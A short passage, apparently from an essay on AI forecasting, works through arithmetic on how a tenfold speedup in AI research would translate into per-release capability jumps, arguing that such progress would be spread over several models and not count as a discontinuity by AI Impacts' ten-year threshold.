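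Even then, the jump is in the speed of research, and the capabilities that research produces take time to catch up. Suppose a company releases a model every two months and its progress suddenly becomes ten times as fast. The next model brings 20 months of progress at the old rate instead of two, a jump of a year and a half by AI Impacts' measure. A single release would exceed that group's ten-year threshold only if progress became more than 60 times as fast, which under Greenblatt's rule would take roughly 1,800 times as much labour with computing power fixed. At ten times the old speed, a decade's worth of progress would still arrive within a year, but it would be spread over six models, none of which would count as a discontinuity.
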